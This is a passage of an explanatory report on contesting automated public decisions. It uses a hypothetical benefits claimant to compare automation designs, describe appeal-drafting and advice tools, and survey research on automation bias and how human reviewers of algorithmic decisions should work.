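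An arbitration award may be set aside if the arbitrator relied too heavily on software, even if a human signed it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could tell if the award contained no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases. A benefits agency whose reviewers follow a tool's recommendations would face the same questions.

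Two construction companies also choose the arbitration service together, and an institution independent of both runs it, whereas Ms A. did not choose the agency's tool and the agency, her opponent, would run it. Success in construction disputes would therefore be weak evidence for letting the agency's tool rule on her benefit.

### Three arrangements compared

Suppose 800 of the agency's 2,600 challenges are valid, meaning they come from people the agency wrongly suspended. A tool supports 90% of the valid challenges and 3% of the other 1,800. That means it supports 774 challenges, 720 valid and 54 invalid, and rejects 1,826, of which 80 are valid. The agency could let the tool decide every challenge, let it grant the ones it supports and send the rest to a reviewer, or have a reviewer decide every challenge with the tool's advice.

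| | Full automation | Automatic grants, human refusals | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the tool closes | 2,600 | 774 | 0 |
| Challenges a person decides | 0 | 1,826 | 2,600 |
| Valid challenges refused unseen | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad challenges granted unseen | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Bad challenges granted unseen if the 3% rises to 15% | 270 | 270 | 0 |

Full automation produces 134 mistakes, about 5% of all challenges. A reviewer who worked without the tool and was right 90% of the time would make 260. If only the number of mistakes mattered, the agency should prefer the tool to this reviewer.

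But of the 800 people with valid challenges, the 80 the tool refuses will tend to be those whose circumstances its designers didn't foresee, or whose evidence it ranks too low. If it treats the register as final, Ms A. is one of them, and submitting the same evidence again won't help her. Full automation would also break UK law whenever it refused someone who had asked for human review.

If the tool grants some challenges automatically, 720 wrongly suspended people get their benefits back immediately, and a person reviews every other challenge. At two hours a challenge, this saves 1,548 hours of staff time a year. The agency could use those hours to check 774 of the suspensions that nobody challenged. About 9% of unchallenged suspensions are wrong, so a random sample of that size would include about 73 people who lost their benefit by mistake.

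The reviewer's remaining work becomes harder in one respect, because he could easily stop expecting to find valid challenges. Only 80 of the 1,826 he receives are valid, about one in 23, and he knows the tool has already rejected them all. If he catches half of the valid ones, 40 people still wrongly lose their benefit.

If the tool only advises, the reviewer gets every file. Nearly a third of the challenges are valid. If he follows the tool every time, he refuses 80 valid challenges and grants 54 bad ones, just as full automation would. If he catches half of the tool's mistakes in each direction and adds none of his own, those numbers fall to 40 and 27.

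At that level of attention, automatic grants wrongly restore 27 more benefits than advice only, and outcomes are otherwise the same. Preventing those errors takes 1,548 hours of staff time, or about 57 hours each. Automatic grants are the better choice unless a wrongly restored benefit costs the agency more than 57 hours of staff pay.

Human checks on grants are much easier to justify if the tool approves more bad challenges. Suppose it approves 15% of the 1,800 bad challenges instead of 3%. It then grants 990 challenges automatically, and 270 of these, more than a quarter, are bad. A reviewer who checked all 990 and caught half of the bad ones would prevent 135 wrong payments in 1,980 hours, or about one every 15 hours.

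The error rate could rise after the tool is in use, because once people learn that it accepts a certain kind of letter, more of them will send one. The number of challenges might rise too. The agency rightly suspended 88,200 people who don't challenge. If 1% of them began to, the agency would receive 882 more bad challenges, and at a 15% error rate the tool would grant about 132 of them. An agency that tests its tool only on old challenges will miss this, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to satisfy a tool.

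### Matching the arrangement to the case

Full automation suits disputes where little is at stake, the rules are complete, and the organisation can easily reverse a mistake. A customer who contests a small late fee by pointing to a payment in the bank's records doesn't need a reviewer, provided she can reach one if the tool rejects her claim. Full automation may also suit larger disputes between parties of similar strength who have both agreed to it and trust whoever runs the tool, although the AI arbitration service still has a human arbitrator for these.

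Automatic grants work best when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant, and the tool can check the decisive fact with a source the affected person doesn't control. Many benefit suspensions meet both conditions. Automatic grants are a poor choice when granting one person's challenge harms someone else. If a university automatically admitted rejected applicants to a full course, it would have to take places from others or exceed its limit. If a platform automatically restored an account closed for harassment, a mistake would harm the victim.

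A tool that only advises suits disputes about credibility, unclear terms or facts the rules didn't anticipate, and any case in which both kinds of mistake are serious. The reviewer needs enough time and independence to disagree with the tool. Otherwise, the tool effectively makes the decision and the review only delays it. When someone challenges the rule itself, for example by objecting to the 0.60 threshold, a tool could collect the relevant evidence, but it shouldn't decide whether its owner's policy is acceptable.

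The agency can let the tool decide some of the 2,600 challenges and leave the others to reviewers. If the register's keeper has already removed Ms A.'s former partner from her address, the tool can confirm this and restore her benefit at once. If the register still lists the partner and her only evidence is the tenancy agreement, a reviewer should decide.

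## Helping the affected person make the case

A reviewer can correct Ms A.'s suspension only if she challenges it. To do that, she has to notice the decision, understand it, decide that objecting is worth the trouble, choose a ground, collect evidence and write to the agency before the deadline. People give up at each of these points for different reasons, so one kind of help is rarely enough.

### Noticing the decision in time

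*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala et al., 2024) examines how people follow up and appeal decisions about land and housing, based on interviews with applicants, advisers and officials in India and the United States. In villages near Chennai, families from the Irula, a marginalised Indigenous community, were applying for land deeds. In two cities near Boston, people were applying for public housing or rent vouchers, or trying to keep them. Algorithms played no part in these decisions, but most of the obstacles involved letters, officials and deadlines, which would remain if software made the decisions.

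The Boston-area applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. The authority used certified mail, which the recipient has to sign for, but its staff admitted that few people answered letters warning of a possible refusal, and one staff member wondered whether the letters arrived. One applicant checked on her application regularly for about a decade before discovering that she was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

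Some employees tried to help. One waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to someone whose address was a homeless shelter, and used Google Translate for people she knew didn't speak English. But this help depended on her goodwill and on what she happened to know about the applicant.

Ms A. will notice that her payment is missing, but she may blame her bank and lose a week. The agency could send her a text message as well as a letter, and start the deadline only once it has confirmed that she received one of them.

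### Understanding what went wrong

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read an invented letter from their city containing a first warning for illegal letting. The letter mentioned a possible fine of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They also received an information sheet about the AI system, based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not yet used. The sheet listed inputs that had raised the person's risk score, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous.

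All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had picked them out, which they couldn't learn from these numbers. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Some would have questioned the software itself, but only if they had never rented out their home, because they would have found it hard to prove their innocence. People who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for details of the model, whereas those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to examine how its developers had built it.

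The letter was imaginary, and the interviewees included engineers, lawyers and designers. A benefits claimant with no money coming in may have less time and less experience of arguing with officials than they do. But the preference for reasons over numbers makes sense in Ms A.'s case too. "The register lists your former partner at your home, and you have not declared a partner" gives her a specific claim to dispute, while "Address data: +0.33" would leave her guessing at the reason.

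Often an adviser reads the explanation first. Schmude and colleagues developed their interface for social counsellors by analysing what the counsellors needed to know, listing requirements, and then designing and evaluating rough and polished versions. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions, and they wanted explanations to be short, simple and sensitive to how clients might feel. A claimant who reads that she resembles known fraudsters may be too frightened to continue. Explanations helped the counsellors find reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with clients, though an interface that counsellors find useful won't necessarily help clients win more cases.

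Huang and Grote propose that caseworkers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people query a model. An organisation may have to limit the number of queries to protect other people's privacy, so someone who doesn't know what to ask could use up their queries without learning anything. A caseworker could help them work out which parts of their life might matter, much as a doctor does with a patient. Huang and Grote also suggest telling people which inputs the model relies on most on average, which would narrow the search.

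The affected person doesn't always need to understand a decision to contest it. One woman in the Boston area won her appeal after the housing authority refused her priority status, but she still couldn't explain why it had refused. Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but not enough, because somebody also has to be able to act on it.

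### Deciding whether to object

The same woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, had not wanted to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to cause trouble. Even after winning, she said she wouldn't do it again. A case manager said she dealt with such fears by speaking to clients in their own language, explaining what would happen if they did nothing, and sometimes asking a friend the client trusted to explain the benefits of appealing.

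The Irula applicants were more willing to contest decisions, but preferred to do so together. Some feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election.

An accusation of fraud gives people more reason to be afraid. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that fraud-detection algorithms have led governments to wrongly accuse thousands of people, with results including bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma. Ms A. might worry that objecting will start a criminal investigation. She needs to be able to discuss this with someone who won't report the conversation to the agency.

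A person contesting a decision may also want to know their chances of success. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) trained models to predict whether an independent reviewer would overturn a US health insurer's refusal to pay. He used past cases from New York and California, keeping only the information a patient could have known before appealing. The models can also classify a description as too vague for a prediction, as they should with "My hospital stay was denied".

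A short description of a case can sometimes help predict whether an appeal will succeed. When California patients with state-regulated commercial plans appealed refusals of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, reviewers overturned more than 80% of those refusals. Gartner compares such predictions to a weather forecast, which may justify carrying an umbrella but not betting one's wellbeing on the result.

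A pessimistic prediction could lead someone to give up an appeal they would have won. The outcome may depend on the insurance contract or medical records, and Gartner notes that patients often can't get these documents. A strong but unusual case could also resemble many that lost. When an appeal is free and carries little risk, it is safer to use predictions to encourage people with promising cases than to turn others away.

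### Choosing a ground

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how different kinds of AI assistance affect a legal choice. The participants were reporting illegal posts to a social media platform, not appealing against decisions about themselves, but they had to match facts to a legal category, which resembles choosing a ground of challenge.

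The researchers randomly assigned 450 people in Germany to three equal groups. Everyone looked through 12 posts on a mock social network. Ten were harmless, and the other two were versions of the same offence under German law, such as incitement to hatred. For an illegal post, participants chose the provision it broke and wrote down their reasons.

One group worked without AI. The second used software that highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. The third had *evaluative support*, which gives evidence for and against several answers without recommending one. Each person in the two AI groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. Evaluative support could also mislead participants, because the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments.

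| | One recommended answer | Evaluative support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the advice was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct choices when the advice was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Evaluative support raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the advice was wrong, roughly tripling the odds of a correct answer. Sekwenz and colleagues report a much larger odds ratio of 10.96 (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 27.65), but it applies only when the wrong provision was a near miss. When the wrong provision was plainly irrelevant, their estimates imply little or no advantage, since most people could see the mistake without support.

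The five-point difference when the advice was right may be due to chance. If it is real, evaluative support produces more correct choices overall only when the tool is wrong more than about 14% of the time. A designer with a very accurate tool might prefer a single recommendation. But people are least likely to notice an error when a recommendation is nearly right, and someone who relies on it may lose a good case. The accuracy tests compared only the two AI groups, so they don't show whether either group did better than people working alone.

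Evaluative support did not improve the reasons people wrote. Two trained raters scored them for legal coverage, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable differences among the three groups. Sekwenz and colleagues think weighing alternatives helps people revise a choice but not construct an argument. They suggest adding prompts that point out missing elements but don't write the argument for the user.

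For Ms A., the main lesson is that a tool should show her several possible grounds, with arguments for and against each. If it recommended only "wrong data", she might overlook "misapplied rule". The experiment is less informative about the rest of her task because the participants had no income at stake, no opponent and no evidence to collect, and each report took only a few minutes.

### Tools that draft appeals

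KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that insurers in the United States increasingly use AI to review claims. Patients can also use AI to appeal denials, as Semuels's *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (2026) points out. Such help could be useful because many denials go unchallenged. In a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, cited in Unell's *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (2026), 21% said that they or a family member had received a denial in the previous year, and only about half of them appealed.

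Some tools help people before they appeal. ProPublica, a US news organisation, offers a free tool called *Claim File Helper* that asks a few questions and generates a letter requesting the records behind an insurer's refusal. The insurer should provide them within 30 days. The records can include case notes, internal messages and phone recordings. Some patients overturned refusals after obtaining recordings of the company's staff introducing errors into their cases.

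Others help with the appeal itself. GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* describes a commercial service that summarises a refusal letter for free, translating phrases such as "adverse benefit determination" into plain English. It then sells appeal documents for $5, or a fuller service for $20. The customer checks and sends the appeal. A drafting tool can also draw on earlier decisions. In Unell's example, an insurer refuses to pay for an MRI scan because the patient has not had an X-ray first. If a California regulator has overturned a similar refusal, the tool could reuse the regulator's wording.

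A vendor's success rate would not show how much its tool helps. According to Unell, about 35% of appeals succeed for plans under the Affordable Care Act, compared with over 80% for Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for older people. A vendor could therefore have a high success rate just because many of its customers have Medicare Advantage plans.

The success rate of appeals can also fall when a tool is helping. Suppose 100 people are refused treatment. Without a tool, 50 appeal and 30 win. With a tool, 80 appeal and 40 win. The success rate drops from 60% to 50%, but ten more people get their treatment. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of the people refused treatment and compare the percentage of each half who eventually won, including people who never appealed in the total.

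Drafting tools can also invent facts, and Sekwenz and colleagues note that language models remain prone to this in legal work. Suppose Ms A. types that her partner left "in the spring" and the tool writes "on 3 March", while the tenancy agreement begins on 20 March. The agency, which already suspects her of fraud, could treat the difference as a lie. A lawyer in the Boston study said credibility matters most when a tenant disputes the authority's account, because people may assume the authority has no reason to misrepresent the facts.

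To reduce this risk, the tool can link each factual statement to a document or to something the user typed, leave a blank where it has neither, and ask her to confirm every date and name. It should check legal citations against the published rules. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but with any model she still has to supply the date her partner left.

### When the number of appeals grows

Sekwenz and colleagues warn that easier reporting could bring platforms more notices and higher costs. Tools that draft appeals could do the same to Ms A.'s agency. Suppose one drafting tool doubles challenges from both rightly and wrongly suspended people. A second tool has people check whether the facts behind their suspension are correct before it offers to draft anything. Suppose it triples challenges from wrongly suspended people and raises those from rightly suspended people by half.

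| | No tool | Drafting only | Facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges from wrongly suspended people | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Challenges from rightly suspended people | 1,800 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Total | 2,600 | 5,200 | 5,100 |
| Share that are valid | 31% | 31% | 47% |
| Staff hours, at two hours each | 5,200 | 10,400 | 10,200 |
| Staff hours per valid challenge | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

These invented figures illustrate why the total number of challenges is a poor measure of whether a tool is causing trouble. The two tools create almost the same amount of work, but the second brings in challenges from 800 more people whom the agency wrongly suspended.

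If the agency hires nobody, either tool causes problems. With a tool that only drafts challenges, reviewers could cut their time on each file from two hours to one. If they kept to two hours, they would be 2,600 challenges behind after a year, and someone who filed a challenge then would wait another year for an answer. The agency might then be tempted to have a machine write its refusals to the machine-written letters.

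Limiting the use of drafting tools would reduce the workload, but it would mostly hurt people who can't write a good letter without one. The agency could instead ask for the essential facts in a short form, so reviewers don't have to search for them in pages of polished prose. It should also budget for more challenges, since many would come from people it has wrongly left without money.

### Software and human advisers

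Software is cheap, is available at night and can explain a letter in many languages. A current language model can also do some of what the lawyers did in the Boston area. Tenants facing the loss of their housing assistance often apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, whereas a lawyer might explain that the tenant was in treatment for depression and that her doctor would review her medication. If a tenant describes a disability without knowing that the housing authority may have to adjust its rules for her, a model could probably identify that possible obligation from her account.

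Human advisers also did things that depended on their relationships and standing. One adviser noticed that housing staff were asking for information that the regulations didn't require. Another found the authority more flexible about missed deadlines once a lawyer was involved. Near Chennai, where officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application, advisers had them sign and date a copy at each follow-up meeting. One village leader ignored repeated requests for a water connection but set it up immediately when a lawyer intervened, because the lawyer could credibly threaten to go to court.

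An adviser can help even when the case is hopeless. One woman accepted that she had no legal defence against losing her housing voucher, but felt that an advocate would have let her leave an intimidating hearing with her dignity.

Advisers who see many cases can also find faults that are invisible in a single file. A lawyer in the Boston study was preparing a case against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants. The lawyer worked with housing organisations to find people the algorithm had rejected, helped them with their refusals, and tested which applications it accepted. Several of Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees thought that people with similar cases should work together to look for patterns of error. *Better Together?* (Schmude et al., 2026) compared eight focus groups with 12 individuals as they learned about an AI system. The groups pooled their understanding but relied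 heavily on social dynamics, so a confident member who is wrong could presumably mislead the others.

There are too few advisers to help everyone. Legal services in the Boston area concentrated on keeping people in their homes, and fewer helped people whose applications had failed. Spending three hours with each of the 2,600 people who challenge Ms A.'s agency would take four or five full-time advisers. If software were enough for two-thirds of them, one or two advisers could help the rest. People should be able to ask for an adviser directly, because those who most need one may be unable to use the software.

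### Who should pay for the tool and control it

Ms A.'s agency could build the best-informed tool, because it holds her data and can rerun the model. But the agency would save money if she gave up. Without breaking any rule, it could steer her towards a new application instead of a challenge. It could leave out the strongest argument against its own rule, or keep her unfinished drafts and use them against her. Even if it did none of this, she would have good reason not to confide in its tool.

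A company that sells an appeal tool at a fixed price earns as much from a hopeless appeal as from a good one. If it took a share of the money recovered instead, it would prefer large claims and might turn away someone owed a few hundred pounds. Even a small fee is a problem for a person whose income has just stopped. A charity or news organisation has less reason to mislead her, but it may run out of funds and can't make the agency release her data.

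Many of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. One asked for someone "equally informed but who did not build the system". For a public benefit, the best arrangement is probably a government-funded independent advice body whose budget the agency can't cut when challenges increase. The agency would have to give that body the decision record and let it run a limited number of what-if queries when a claimant asks. The body would choose the software, publish how it performs and keep conversations confidential, so that the agency would see only what the claimant decided to send.

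The agency should still explain its own decisions clearly. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested the city contact people and discuss the reasons before issuing any warning.

### What good help would do for Ms A.

Suppose Ms A. has a month to object. On the day her payment stops, she receives a text message and a letter with a link to the independent advice service. She photographs the letter, and the service's software shows her the deadline, the agency's suspicion that she has an undeclared partner, and the register entry. She replies that her partner has moved out.

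The software then sets out the arguments for and against each of her possible grounds. For "wrong data", she has a tenancy agreement in her former partner's name, but people sometimes rent homes they don't live in. For "misapplied rule", the agency has produced no evidence of concealment, but it may treat an undeclared partner on the register as enough. She decides to use both grounds. With her permission, the service asks the agency what her score would be without the register entry, and the agency replies that it would be 0.38.

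The software lists what would strengthen her case: the tenancy agreement, confirmation from the landlord that her former partner has moved in, and a request to the register's keeper to correct the entry. It drafts a short letter:

> The address register lists my former partner at my home, but this is out of date. I enclose a tenancy agreement for their new home. The tenancy began before you suspended my benefit. Without the register entry, your own software gives me a score of 0.38, which is below your threshold of 0.60. You have also not shown that I concealed anything. Please restore my benefit and pay what I have missed.

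Ms A. doesn't want to ask the landlord herself, so an adviser telephones him and adds his written confirmation. The adviser also checks whether she can get emergency support and tells her what to expect if the agency asks for an interview. She reads the letter, corrects one date and sends it in the first week. The service keeps a dated receipt, and the adviser follows up if the agency has not replied within a month.

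## Supporting the reviewer without steering the outcome

A reviewer at the agency now has Ms A.'s letter, the tenancy agreement and the landlord's confirmation. The agency's tool has processed the same file and recommends refusing her challenge, because the register still lists her former partner at her home. The reviewer has the power to disagree, but whether he does depends partly on what he sees first and how much time he has.

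### A sound review, in order

He should begin with her letter and write down the two claims she disputes, that her former partner lives with her and that she concealed something. If he opened the fraud score first, he might ask whether her letter was strong enough to outweigh a score of 0.71, when the question is whether the agency had grounds to suspend her.

Next he checks the facts. He compares the dates on the register entry and the tenancy agreement, and he may call the landlord or ask the register's keeper when anyone last confirmed the entry. Software can help at this stage by finding the rule and putting the documents side by side, as long as it doesn't recommend an outcome yet.

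He then forms a view and records it in a sentence or two. He writes that the partner moved out before the suspension, that the agency has no evidence of concealment, and that the benefit should resume. He also notes what would change his mind.

The reviewer opens the tool's advice only now, and he should pay more attention to its reasons than to its verdict. If the tool had flagged that the landlord is Ms A.'s brother, he would have a new fact to check. Here the advice only repeats the register entry, which he already knows is out of date, so he has no reason to change his view.

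The reviewer may need more options than upholding or lifting the suspension. In a less clear case, he might restore payments provisionally while he waits for a document. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options people have when they work with automated decisions, as well as what data they see and how much time they have.

Finally, the reviewer gives his reasons in a letter that answers each of her points. Abiri thinks there should be a duty to respond to the substantial ones. If the tool's advice changed his mind, the reviewer records why, so that later readers of the file can tell his reasoning from the tool's.

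### What pulls reviewers off course

Automation bias can lead to what Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls errors of commission and omission. The reviewer makes an error of commission if he follows the tool's advice to refuse even though the tenancy agreement contradicts it. He makes an error of omission if he never asks whether Ms A. concealed anything because the tool didn't prompt him to.

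*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. Ms A.'s reviewer may have two anchors, the score of 0.71 and the suspension itself, before he reads any evidence. The tool's advice then looks like independent confirmation, although all three come from the same register entry.

In 2019, Green and Chen studied a similar problem by asking people to assess criminal defendants while seeing an algorithm's risk score. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the CNIL, Barot (2024) reports that the participants did worse than the algorithm alone and couldn't judge their own performance or the algorithm's. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the participants anchored on the score, which in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

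Workload makes accepting the advice more tempting. Barot notes that people with very little time to decide follow an algorithm's suggestions closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An agency could easily create the same effect by letting reviewers uphold a suspension with one click but requiring a page of explanation to lift it.

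Fear of blame can have the same result. If Ms A.'s reviewer restores her benefit and she turns out to be lying, a manager can trace the loss to him. If he wrongly refuses her, he can say he followed the tool, and the agency may never discover the mistake.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software scored the answers to 24 questions and suggested a profile, but a caseworker made the final choice. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that caseworkers corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the figure at just under 1%, based on early statistics. Caseworkers had to justify a choice only if it differed from the software's. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble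 with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Many job centres were dissatisfied with the software despite the low correction rate. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. Some caseworkers influenced the result through the answers they entered, which wouldn't show up as a correction. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) concludes from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how staff oversee such systems. Warning reviewers about automation bias is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

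### What the experiments found

In 2022, Green argued against relying on human overseers. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that most research contradicted their central assumption, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. People deferred too much in some settings and overrode at the wrong times in others. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

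Green did report an exception, a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users overrode many of its errors. But he concluded that oversight policies mostly create a false sense of security and shift blame from an agency's leaders to its frontline staff. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. About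 a third decided alone, another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The advice still changed the outcomes. Participants working alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men, so reviewers can evidently disagree with a tool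 often and still pick up its bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, while cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but did not seem similarly better at accepting correct advice.

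Professional knowledge only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a tool's recommendation. Barot describes a 2021 experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a recommendation from a machine learning system. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't.

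Automation bias seems weaker among experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field.

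Experts may instead dismiss advice too easily. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match the algorithm's score. When the two differed, they explained the score away by pointing to the algorithm's emphasis on historical data and its lack of context. Their criticism may well be fair, but it applies to every score, so it doesn't help them tell which scores are wrong.

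*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They may still have done better than people alone. Suppose Ms A.'s agency has a tool that makes 134 mistakes a year and a reviewer who would make 260 without it. Together they might make 200, which is 60 fewer than the reviewer would make alone but 66 more than the tool would.

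### How far the findings apply to challenges

In these studies, people received advice before a first decision or checked a machine's output. Ms A.'s reviewer is deciding a challenge, and the differences could make him more or less likely to follow the tool. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. For public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, find no concrete answer in existing research about which techniques to use.

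Green expects review after the decision to do little good in most settings, because people are bad at evaluating algorithms' judgements. That argument is strongest when the reviewer has only the facts the algorithm had. Ms A. has sent new evidence, which the reviewer can check without judging the algorithm. Many of the experiments also involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, whereas the reviewer here mainly has to find out where someone was living in a particular week.

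A reviewer who lifts a suspension is also saying that their employer made a mistake. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants in the Joint Research Centre's study, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They had no earlier company decision to defend, so reviewers, who do, could favor the company even more strongly.

Reviewers can depart from a first decision. They usually did in the hepatitis drug appeals that Gartner analysed, but those reviewers were independent of the insurers.

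The percentages from experiments on first decisions are therefore a poor forecast of what Ms A.'s reviewer will do. The effects of time pressure, extra effort and fear of blame are more likely to apply to the review, because they don't depend on whether anyone has already decided the case.

### Comparing review designs

**Judging before seeing the advice.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The evidence for this is indirect. In a 2021 experiment that Barot describes, doctors made diagnoses after seeing advice labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they hadn't yet formed a view, rather than because they deferred to machines. She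 also cites research in which advice had less influence, but still some, when it contradicted a person's existing opinion.

Reviewers who form a view before seeing the tool's advice may cling to that view when the tool is right. Barot notes that people have the most to gain in accuracy from advice they disagree with, so the agency should require reviewers to respond to the tool's reasons and let them change their minds without penalty. The software also has to save their first view before it shows the advice. Above all, reviewers need time to examine the whole file themselves, so this design saves them little reading.

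The tool could list the evidence for and against the suspension without recommending a decision. The best evidence for this design is Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, in which this kind of evaluative support helped members of the public resist wrong advice. Reviewers know the rules better than those participants did, so it may help them less.

Showing the reviewer evidence on both sides is different from explaining why the tool recommends refusal. Green cites studies in which explanations didn't help people use algorithmic predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Displaying the tool's confidence could have a similar effect, since the reviewer may anchor on a figure like "92% certain". For two-sided evidence to work, the tool must have access to everything Ms A. sent, and the reviewer must be able to open each document. He also needs enough training to notice when something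 is missing from both lists, such as the fact that there is no proof of concealment.

**Hiding the first outcome** from the reviewer is a direct response to anchoring, but none of the experiments above tested it on challenges. It is also hard to do completely, because Ms A.'s letter says the agency suspended her. The agency can still hide the score, the tool's advice and any earlier staff notes until the reviewer has recorded a view.

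The reviewer must eventually see the automated score and the agency's conclusions. Abiri argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when the reasons for a decision depend on it. Without the score and its inputs, Ms A.'s reviewer couldn't tell that the register entry had caused the suspension. A two-stage file gives the reviewer the facts first and the agency's conclusions afterwards. Somebody has to prepare the file carefully, since a document titled "fraud case" would reveal the agency's conclusion in the first stage.

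**A second reviewer for refusals.** The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects, such as a withdrawal of funds. It also recommends recording how often the reviewers disagree and having a procedure for resolving disagreements. The checklist is guidance and gives no test results.

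A second reviewer who sees the first one's refusal has another anchor, so he should start from the documents. If the agency requires both reviewers to treat the register as correct, they will make the same mistake about Ms A., so the second reviewer needs the power to question that presumption, or at least to refer it to someone who can.

Having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the advice looks like the best starting point, because it needs no new research tool and leaves a record of how the advice influenced the decision. Lists of evidence for both sides fit well with this approach, since the reviewer can use them while still forming a view. Whether to add a second reviewer depends on how many mistakes remain after the first review and on the cost.

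These designs won't help reviewers who are afraid to disagree with the system. The EDPS recommends that reviewers' job descriptions state that they may override the system, and that they be able to halt it without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. Training should cover known failures, such as an out-of-date register. But Green reports that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system, so training can't replace giving reviewers enough time and authority.

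### What careful review costs

At 10 minutes each, 2,600 challenges a year take about 433 hours, a quarter of a full-time job. At 90 minutes each, they take 3,900 hours, or about two and a quarter jobs. The agency allows two hours for a full review, so spending 90 minutes on a challenge leaves 30 minutes for the decision letter and other paperwork.

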